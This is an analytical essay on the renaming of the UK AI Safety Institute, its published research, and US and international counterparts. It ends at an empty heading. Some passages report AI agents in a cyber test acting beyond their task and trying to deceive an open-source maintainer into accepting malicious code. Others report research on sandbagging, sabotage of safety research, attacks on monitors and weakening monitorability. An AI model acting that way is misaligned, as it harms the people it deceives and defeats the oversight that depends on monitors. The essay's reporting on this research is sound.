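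This is a good argument for testing unreleased models, but little of the published work depended on access to them. The fraud study used models that were already available, and a Home Office laboratory with good engineers could have run it. The argument is even weaker for abuse images, because offenders mostly adapt open models, so early access to closed ones helps less. Permission to test matters more, and the home secretary shares the power to grant it.

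Joint work is therefore reasonable for fraud, because it combines the institute's knowledge of the models with the police's knowledge of the criminals. The institute's technical staff are still useful for work on abuse images, but the reason to put that work there is their skills, not the access to frontier models that sets the institute apart from other public bodies.

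## What the institute has studied since

Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Its publications are the best public test of that promise, because a finished study is firmer evidence than a job advert or a research plan. But publications lag behind decisions, sometimes by a year or more, so papers from the spring of 2025 mostly show what staff chose to do under the old name. The institute also keeps some results secret, especially on weapons.

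### A count of the blog

The AI Security Institute lists 97 blog posts dated between 5 February 2024 and 26 October 2026, 25 from before the renaming and 72 from after it. The table sorts them by main subject, based on each post's title and one-line summary. Each post counts once, and a post about grants counts under the subject the grants fund. The "general" row includes posts that span several subjects, describe testing methods or software, or give news of the institute and its partnerships.

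| Main subject | Before: 5 Feb 2024 to 13 Feb 2025 | First year after: 14 Feb 2025 to 13 Feb 2026 | Later: 14 Feb to 26 Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons science (chemistry and biology) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyber-attacks and cyber defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Safeguards and protection of models | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Societal effects | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
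| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 25 | 33 | 39 |

Since the renaming, loss of control has been the largest subject, with 18 of the 46 posts outside the general row. Sorting the posts involves judgement, and two of the 18 are borderline. They concern whether AI agents can break out of a test environment or work out who is testing them, so they could also be classed as testing methods. That would leave 16, still well ahead of the nine on cyber. The Center for AI Policy had feared that the institute would limit itself to harms with a human perpetrator, but its published work has not been limited in that way.

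The cyber row is more surprising because the institute published no post mainly about cyber-attacks in the year after it added "security" to its name. All nine appeared after 19 February 2026. They are more likely a response to new models than to the new name, since several report tests of a particular model soon after its release. In April 2026, for example, the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks.

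Posts on societal effects rose from two to five, then fell to three in the last period, which lasted about eight months. Their rate has stayed roughly the same, but they make up a smaller share of the blog because posts on loss of control and cyber have multiplied.

Only six of the early posts have a single subject, too few for the first column to support a comparison of shares. The column also understates how much security work the institute was already doing, because several of the 19 general posts reported tests of cyber and biological skills alongside other things. Staff growth could easily explain the rise in the total without the renaming. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, according to its home page.

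Counting blog posts is also an imperfect way to measure research. The institute's main persuasion paper of 2026 has no post of its own in the list, so the count understates the societal work in the last period. A two-paragraph notice also counts the same as an experiment with tens of thousands of people. The individual studies are better evidence of where the institute put its effort.

### Political persuasion

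Some of the largest experiments the institute has published under its new name concern ordinary politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. In the treatment groups, the researchers told the model to argue for a set position. They then compared these groups' final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

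The team studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. Model size and arguments tailored to each person, two common fears, made little difference. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness, and giving the model personal information about the user added about 0.4 points.

Instructions and extra training had more effect. Models told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger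 commercial model. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* announced the work's publication in *Science* on 4 December 2025, ten months after the renaming. The project had probably begun under the old name, because the researchers had to finish one large experiment, train models on its results and run two more before they released the paper in July 2025. But the third experiment included a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025, so the institute was still recruiting people for this research at least six weeks after Kyle's announcement.

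### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The next big persuasion study avoids the problem of lag. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) re-contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments. Those conversations therefore took place from late 2025 onwards, well after the renaming.

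The paper, first released in June 2026, covers four experiments in which AI systems competed against human persuaders on British policy questions. The experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find naturally persuasive people.

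AI was more persuasive than people in every comparison. It moved opinions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public, 5.6 more than the best performers from the tournament and 4.6 more than the debaters. It also beat 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them, among other things, what the AI would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

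The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human length and speed, and then the two did equally well. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The likely reason for the drop is that the AI made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which was which.

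In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p, compared with a chat about something unrelated. Eighteen canvassers took part, all from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

These effects are large, but the setting was artificial. The participants were paid volunteers who typed to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. By the follow-up, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

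The institute has so far continued to study persuasion, contrary to Birtwistle's fear that it would give up its wider social research. Christopher Summerfield, the institute's original choice to lead its societal work, co-wrote both persuasion papers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists human influence next to cyber security, chemistry and biology.

### Emotional use of chatbots

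On 18 December 2025, eight days after Victoria Collins raised emotional dependence on chatbots in the Commons debate, the institute released research on the subject. The Guardian reported that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support (Milmo, 2025).

A figure like this shows little more than that the habit is common. Someone who once asked a chatbot how to cope with a bad day counts the same as someone who talks to one every night. Finding out whether the habit is harmful requires a study that follows the same people over time.

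The institute has studied how AI companions affect people. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen described a pattern resembling addiction, in which people sought out an AI companion more and more while enjoying it less. People became most attached to systems that were moderately relationship-seeking, and emotional conversations brought no lasting benefit to their psychological or social wellbeing. Gausen suggested that companies may be causing this by accident. If a developer trains a model on which replies people like at the time, the training may favour traits that please users at first and hurt them later.

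This research is about as far from weapons and crime as the institute's work gets. No one is attacking a lonely user, and the developer may be following normal commercial practice. The institute named damage to psychological wellbeing as a concern in 2024 and has since begun to measure it.

The institute has also run smaller projects. In September 2025 it published a large study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In February 2026 it reported a pilot study, run alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. That spring it published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

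The subject of this research has stayed the same, but its framing has moved closer to security, in keeping with the institute's new name, at least in one overview. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which reviews two years of this research with more than 80,000 participants, opens with state-linked operators who use AI to get hired under false identities, extremist recruiters and foreign influence operations. In the persuasion experiments, people discussed policy with a chatbot that a research team had set up, and none of these actors appeared.

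### Loss of control and alignment

The institute has put more grant money into alignment than into any other subject for which it has announced awards. In February 2026 it named the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, its fund for outside research. By then, new partners had increased the fund to £27 million. The earlier round of 20 grants, for research on AI's wider effects on society, offered up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

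The comparison is imperfect because the £27 million comes from a coalition of funders, not only the institute, and may also pay for later rounds. The two schemes also began at different times. The institute invited applications for the societal grants in October 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, and announced the winners in April 2025 under its new name. Those awards are therefore weak evidence of its priorities after the change, and the Alignment Project is a better guide.

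The institute's own staff have concentrated on how to detect models that misbehave. In one project, they ran a game to test ten ways of detecting a model that hides its abilities during an evaluation. In others, they checked whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and attacked the monitoring systems that leading companies use internally.

In December 2026 the institute published its most worrying findings in this area. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) covers whether monitors can still catch an AI agent that does something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning as the agent works and can block a harmful step. This method depends on certain conditions, such as written reasoning that reflects what the agent is really doing. Taylor and colleagues found that many of these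 conditions are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

This followed up a forecast from seven months earlier, in which the institute drew on 25 interviews with experts to set out how oversight might deteriorate, as AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains. Its staff then tracked the conditions it had described while testing new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls the subject a priority research area. The post appeared two days after the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

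By then the institute had experienced the problem itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. Staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to go far beyond their task. Among other things, they tried to persuade the volunteer who maintained a piece of open-source software to accept malicious code. In October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted this kind of "supply-chain" attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust.

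The episode shows that "safety" and "security" are hard to separate in this work. While running a security test to measure how well a model could attack computer systems, the institute found a safety failure, in which agents deceived a stranger without being told to.

The institute's published findings are also hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's fear that it would go easy on companies it works with. It has agreements with Anthropic and collaborates with OpenAI on the security of their models. Yet it publicly named Anthropic's Mythos 5 in its account of the incident, and in September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The institute may still be withholding other bad results, but if it wanted to protect its partners, it probably would have withheld these too.

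### Cyber-attacks and weapons

Until the end of 2025, the institute shared its security test results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Frontier AI Trends Report, published on 18 December 2025, was its first public overview and drew on two years of tests.

In one of its starkest results, UK AISI reported that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people work out why a biology experiment in the laboratory had gone wrong. That skill matters for weapons because practical failures stop many amateurs who can find instructions, but it matters just as much to a student developing a vaccine. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also cautions that these are controlled tests and do not measure real-world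 use.

The report is better evidence about AI than about the institute's priorities. The tests began in November 2023, so more than half of the period the report covers falls before the renaming. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also notes that the institute combined its results to illustrate broad trends, which makes it hard to separate the work staff did before the renaming from their later work.

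The institute's cyber research became much more visible in 2026. In March it reported how seven models had performed on two simulated networks it had built as tests. By the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling every few months, and the doubling was getting faster.

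The July 2026 comparison of open and closed models belongs to the same series. It found a narrower gap, of four to seven months. This matters because a company can withdraw or restrict a closed model that proves dangerous, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. If the gap is five months, defenders have about that long to prepare before anyone can run an equivalent system without supervision.

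These figures need some caution because they may depend on how much computing power an agent can use on a task, which testers usually cap. When institute staff raised the cap, models solved harder tasks, and the frontier seemed to move at a different speed. A gap in months could also change if one kind of model makes better use of extra computing power than the other.

In late October 2026, the AI Security Institute published two posts on weapons science, its first on the subject in a long time. In one, staff tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would weaken any attempt to control access to the originals. The other examined filtering, in which developers remove dangerous material from a model's training data. The institute reported that, in a 2025 paper with the research group EleutherAI, it had found filtering ten times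 better than later defences at withstanding attempts to retrain a language model for harm. The results were less encouraging for open models of proteins, where filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities but did not necessarily survive retraining.

Biology featured prominently in the Trends Report, so the lack of earlier posts on weapons does not mean that staff had neglected the subject. A count of blog posts is a less reliable measure of the institute's work on weapons than of its work on other subjects.

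The institute published no new measurements of models' cyber skills between late July and late October 2026. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident that summer and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A reader who saw only those three months might wrongly conclude that the institute had lost interest in cyber security.

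### Whether the institute now covers only security

Between the renaming and the end of October 2025, the institute published seven posts on loss of control or societal effects, including its study of chatbots and voters. Rachovitsa's claim in November 2025 that the institute now covered only security risks was therefore wrong.

How wrong Rachovitsa was depends on what "security" means. She defined it as protecting AI models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people. Of the 46 single-subject posts since February 2025, only the six on safeguards and the protection of models clearly fit that definition. In the government's broader sense, which also includes weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, 20 are about security. The other 26 deal with loss of control or societal effects. One could argue that a model that escapes human control also threatens national security, but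 then the word covers most of what Rachovitsa means by safety, and her complaint loses its force.

She is on firmer ground about bias. No post since the renaming has the unequal treatment of different groups as its main subject.

The 2026 persuasion study comes closest to an exception. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the AI's lead over human persuaders held for people of different backgrounds, political views and personalities, and found a clear lead in 45 of 49 subgroups. But they did not report whether the model gave some groups worse arguments or less accurate information.

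The career and image studies of February 2024 remain the institute's clearest published tests for bias. It published nothing comparable in the 12 months before Kyle ruled the subject out or in the 20 months after. His instruction may have ended unpublished work or kept staff from starting new work. The publications are equally consistent with the institute having already stopped studying bias.

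## Why the change came when it did, and what other countries did

The institute's research did not change abruptly in February 2025, so it can't explain why the name changed that month. Kyle announced the new name three days after Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration at the AI summit in Paris, and some commentators concluded that he wanted to please Donald Trump. Kyle himself said that the name described what the institute already did, and that the change would help Britain "unleash AI and grow the economy".

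### From the growth plan to the delayed bill

In January 2025 the government launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to make Britain one of the world's main centres of AI innovation. Trump returned to office the same month. One of his first acts, as Meyer noted, was to rescind Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil liberties among other things.

On 3 February 2025, eleven days before the renaming, the British government was still promising a law on AI. In a written statement to Parliament, *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI*, Kyle (2025) said the law would place "binding requirements" on the few companies developing the most powerful systems and "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute". Most of the statement concerned a voluntary code for protecting AI systems from attackers, and Kyle used "security" in that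 narrow technical sense.

The Paris summit ended on 11 February. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to *France’s AI Action Summit* by CSIS, an American think tank. Britain did not sign. Its government said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". It said it agreed with much of the declaration, and signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cyber security. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following Trump, saying "This isn't about the US".

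JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told the summit "I am not here to talk about AI safety", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The Law Gazette reported that he also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His main target was the European Union, but Britain's planned law would also have mostly affected American companies.

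On 13 February Axios (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in the institute's name. Kyle announced the change the next day at the Munich Security Conference. Vance spoke there the same day and attacked European limits on speech.

Later in February, unnamed Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers would not publish the AI bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* explained that the bill would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing.

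### A more accurate name

If Kyle only wanted a better name for the institute, its research should be much the same before and after the change, and the timing should have little to do with the US government.

The institute's research fits this explanation fairly well, because the institute had stopped publishing tests for bias before the renaming and continued to study its other main subjects afterwards.

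The timing is harder to explain. Labour had been in office for seven months, and "AI Safety Institute" was no less accurate in February 2025 than it had been the previous autumn. One plausible explanation is that the Munich Security Conference happens once a year and is an obvious place to announce a body with "security" in its name.

Kyle's wording is harder to explain. He could have said only that the institute tests for weapons and cyber-attacks. But he also named two things it would not focus on, and one of them, freedom of speech, had never been among its listed subjects. He probably did this because he thought somebody suspected the institute of focusing on them.

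The new name is also less accurate in one respect, because it poorly describes loss of control, the largest subject on the institute's blog since the renaming.

### Alignment with Washington

If Kyle was trying to please Washington, we would expect him to have dropped the subjects that Trump's allies disliked and kept the ones they accepted. We would also expect the government to have given way on related questions at about the same time.

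Republicans had made their objections clear well before Trump returned to office. In the summer of 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. Senator Ted Cruz said the bill would create "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and members of big technology companies, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Cruz also attacked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the institute, because its guidance on generative AI listed misinformation and the amplification of social biases among the risks. The committee accepted a Cruz amendment to stop federal agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", Transformer reported.

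The word "safety" was also losing favour in Congress. Axios noted that in 2024 a House committee approved a bipartisan bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability". Months before Vance went to Paris, British officials could have worked out which parts of an AI safety institute might annoy a Republican government.

Kyle's two exclusions closely match these complaints. Bias was one of Cruz's targets, and censorship was one of Vance's in Paris, where he said that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", according to the BBC. Vance's Munich speech can't have prompted the exclusions, because Meyer quoted them in an article published hours before he spoke. British officials may have guessed what he would say, but they did not need to, since he had raised censorship three days earlier.

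Britain also had a practical reason to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not immediately retaliate. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* records that the media linked Britain's change of direction on AI to a wider effort to avoid tariffs by aligning with the new administration.

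The Guardian's Labour sources are the closest thing to inside testimony, but they were talking about the bill, not the institute's name. Their comments make it more likely that ministers had Washington in mind when they chose the name, though the government may have had different reasons for delaying the bill and renaming the institute. The sources who told Axios about the planned name did not give the motive. No official appears to have said on the record that Kyle chose the name to please Trump.

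Some evidence suggests that Britain was not following Washington when it refused to sign in Paris. CSIS concluded that the two countries refused "for very different reasons". The Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, while the British wanted more on national security. RUSI says several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused, so a refusal does not show that a government was following Washington. But a government that refused in order to please Trump would still have needed to give the press another reason, and Birtwistle's difficulty in finding the disagreement suggests that the official reason was weak.

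Kyle's own speech is better evidence against this explanation. Three days after Vance declined to talk about AI safety, Kyle told an international audience in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, a warning that a minister who cared only about pleasing Vance would have left out.

The United States had also not yet renamed its own institute, so Britain had no American renaming to copy. A week after Kyle's announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that the US institute faced deep cuts, although Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing. Britain kept its institute and continued to test American models. If Britain was aligning itself with the United States, this affected how ministers described the institute much more than what the institute did.

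### Reassurance about growth

Kyle made the economic case openly, calling AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress" in a statement to Axios. He began his written statement of 24 February with the Action Plan and argued that none of its benefits were possible unless Britain could reduce the risks. On this reading, the new name was a signal to companies that the state would look for a few grave dangers and otherwise leave them alone.

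If so, the announcement should have been aimed partly at business and imposed nothing on it, and both were true. Kyle published it alongside an agreement with Anthropic, and he assured companies in Munich that the institute's tests were no barrier to selling their products. Computing interpreted the message as saying that safety could not come at the expense of progress, and noted that the economy was weak enough for people to celebrate growth of 0.1%. Computing's *IT Essentials* cited a report in The Times that Kyle met executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in his first three months in the job. Those meetings are weak evidence, because a technology secretary would be expected to meet technology companies.

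Economic growth does not explain the change well, because the institute had never held business back. It could not block a product, and its published bias research consisted of two small studies, so ruling out the subject made almost no difference to companies. They did have reason to fear the planned AI bill, but Kyle reaffirmed it after the Action Plan came out. Growth does not explain the mention of free speech either. A company deciding whether to build a data centre in Britain will care about electricity prices and planning permission, and probably not about whether a small research body studies political opinions.

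This motive is hard to separate from the wish to suit Washington, because most leading AI companies are American. The BBC reported that UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign in Paris, partly because it would keep open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". A minister could sincerely believe that staying on good terms with Trump was part of a growth policy.

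### Why the dates can't prove a motive

The events of February would have looked the same to outsiders whether the new name was chosen months earlier or only days before. Officials could have proposed it in autumn 2024, because they were tired of explaining that the institute did not police chatbots' opinions, and then waited for the Munich Security Conference. The announcement would still have come three days after the Paris summit, since the dates of both events were set in advance. Or Kyle could have made the decision on 12 February, the day after hearing about Vance's speech.

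The known documents only slightly narrow down when the government chose the new name. The memorandum with Anthropic shows that it had done so by 13 February, and the department's register gives a less reliable date of 10 February, the day before Vance's Paris speech. Kyle still used "AI Safety Institute" on 3 February, but he may already have decided on the change, because a minister would not normally use a new name before announcing it.

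American influence could have played a part even if the government decided on the change before 11 February. Trump had won the election three months earlier, and Cruz had also complained before that date.

A better test would be when officials wrote their advice to Kyle, which other names they considered, and whether they mentioned the United States. Without that advice, Kyle's wording is better evidence than the timing. The promise not to focus on free speech makes much more sense as a message to American Republicans, or to British critics who shared their worries about censorship, than as a description of the institute's work or an offer to investors.

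### What happened to the American institute

The American government went further than the British and was blunter about it. In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised agreement to the outside scientists who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, Biometric Update reported. The instruction followed an order in which Trump demanded AI systems free from "ideological bias" and "engineered social agendas".

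In June Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security", according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. Kyle, by contrast, had cited national security as the reason for the British institute's work and as proof that it did not judge speech. The new American name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and the word "innovation" indicates a commercial purpose much more clearly than anything in the British name.

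The two governments also treated bias differently. Kyle said that the institute's staff should not decide what counts as bias. Trump's AI plan called for NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks, and for federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who kept them "free from top-down ideological bias", as Brookings reported. That rule requires American officials to decide what counts as ideological bias. The US government therefore shifted its attention from the unequal treatment of social groups to political slant in models' output, and Britain did not take up the latter.

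Testing continued in both countries. The House Science Committee (2026) describes CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models, and CAISI worked with the British institute on Kimi K3 in July 2026. In the month of the British renaming, a former senior official at the US Commerce Department told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might not matter in the short term, but was more concerned that the government would lose track of what the most powerful models could do. By that standard, losing staff and access is a bigger danger than dropping the word "safety".

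In October 2026 the American body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government had by then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. Britain has used the name "AI Security Institute" since February 2025 and kept it when the institute left its parent department in July 2026.

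### The international network

In November 2024, ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and run tests together: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A week after the British renaming, Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, told the regulatory news service MLex that the network's future was uncertain but less endangered than it looked (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*).

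By the summer, Britain and the United States wanted the network to change its name too, according to Rachovitsa. Members discussed the idea at a meeting in Canada but did not approve it because some objected, Kim said in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). Rachovitsa quotes Kim's response to the tensions over British and American policy: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

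His remark is a good answer to anyone who thinks a new name changes the risks. It is a weaker answer to Kyle, who had also said that the work would continue, but it does raise the awkward question for Kyle of why other countries needed to drop the word "safety" if the science was the same.

The members rejected a proposal to change the network's name at their summer meeting, but in early December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reported that this followed "UK-led calls" to abandon the old name. Rachovitsa's statement that the members had rejected the proposal dates from November, a few weeks before the change.

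Britain became the network's coordinator when the name changed. DSIT said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of evaluation keep pace with AI. Kim similarly said that the network needed to realign its priorities with rapid changes in AI. Neither reason explains why the members dropped "safety", because a network that measures AI can also measure its safety. Their decision not to replace it with "security" looks like a compromise.

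Britain's part in renaming the international network suggests that ministers wanted more than an accurate name for their own institute. The institute's close work with Britain's intelligence and defence agencies may explain "security" in its own name, but it doesn't explain why a network that includes Canada and Kenya dropped "safety". Britain may have wanted to keep the United States involved. Rachovitsa says the United States stayed out of the network's second and third joint tests, while Britain took part in both and helped to lead them. The United States is still a member, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the renamed network's agreed practices for automated tests. However, no British official has said that the network was renamed to keep the United States involved, and it might have stayed without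 the change.

### Who kept "safety"

Most of the network's other members still use the word "safety" in their names. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post written after the network was renamed, mentions the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Safety Unit of the EU's AI Office.

| Network member | National or EU body | "Safety" in the name |
|---|---|---|
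| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| European Union | AI Office | Only in its Safety Unit |
| France | INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and "sécurité" | Depends on the translation |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| Kenya | No details announced | – |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Yes |
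| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Dropped in February 2025 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Dropped in June 2025 |

Australia chose the word "Safety" for its institute's name nine months after Britain dropped it, and about a week before the international network of AI safety institutes dropped it too. India, which is not one of the network's ten members, announced an AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025.

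France is the closest precedent for Britain's change. Its government created INESIA, whose full name includes the word "sécurité", on 31 January 2025, before Vance's visit to Paris and two weeks before Kyle's announcement. But "sécurité" can mean protection from accidents as well as from enemies, so the name doesn't show that France had chosen "security" over "safety", as Britain was about to do.

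South Korea is a more useful comparison. In October 2025 Kim said that safety institutes around the world were shifting from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). If he was right, other institutes were moving towards the work that Kyle had put first, and South Korea's did so without changing its name. Britain could have done the same, since its institute had already spent more than a year as the AI Safety Institute testing whether models could help with weapons and cyber-attacks.

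## Money, place in government and political use up to December 2026

Money, senior staff and the prime minister's time are scarce, so how ministers allocate them is better evidence of their priorities than a name change, which requires little of any of them. Most of this evidence dates from 2026, after a change of prime minister and a jump in AI capabilities, so it can show how much the government values the institute now but not whether the renaming is the reason.

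### The institute's own money and staff

The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. An Associated Press report from November 2026, published by ABC News as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, implies a similar amount. It says the American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, which would put the British figure near $80 million. The agency may have started from the institute's own number, so this isn't independent confirmation. The comparison lends support to a Cabinet Office spokesperson's claim that Britain has the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", which the Press Association quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

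Ministers have also announced much larger sums for AI, including two of £500 million each that could easily be mistaken for the institute's budget.

| Sum | What it pays for | Is it the institute's own budget? |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million, 2023 | The Frontier AI Taskforce | No, but the taskforce became the institute |
| £66 million a year | The institute | Yes |
| £27 million, by February 2026 | Outside research on alignment | Only in part, because other funders contributed |
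| £500 million, described in June 2026 | Investment in British AI firms | No |
| £500 million, latest Budget | Testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils | At most in part |

A minister described the investment fund to the House of Lords on 16 June, in a debate published on Parallel Parliament. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions the Budget money and says it is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement does not break down either amount. The whole £500 million would fund the institute for more than seven years at the current rate, so most of it is probably for other things.

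The government put spending on frontier AI testing under the same heading as protecting hospitals and councils from hackers, which is how one would expect ministers to budget for a security body.

Staff figures are less complete. The number of technical staff roughly tripled between May 2024 and October 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, put it at "over a hundred" experts. Two figures are not enough to tell whether hiring sped up or slowed down after February 2025.

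### Who runs it

The best-documented link in the institute's senior appointments is with Downing Street, which suggests that the new name did not mean handing the institute to the intelligence agencies. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then left both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

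The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Ian Hogarth, who chaired it at the time of the renaming, had owned shares in Anthropic, so he had ties to the technology industry. Neither the notice about Leung nor the institute's page naming the directors mentions a career in intelligence, although people do not always disclose such careers.

Turnover among the institute's scientists may be a bigger risk than an unsuitable name, because its standing rests on expertise. In 2026 it lost its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer, although Leung's new posts keep some of her knowledge in government.

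The movement of people between government and AI companies also worries Parliament. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford on 4 September. Clifford, who had told MPs in 2023 that unacceptable bias was a safety risk, had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made. Clifford did not run the institute, but the letter shows how closely connected government and AI companies are, and the institute recruits from this same small circle and tests the companies' products.

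### From DSIT to the Cabinet Office

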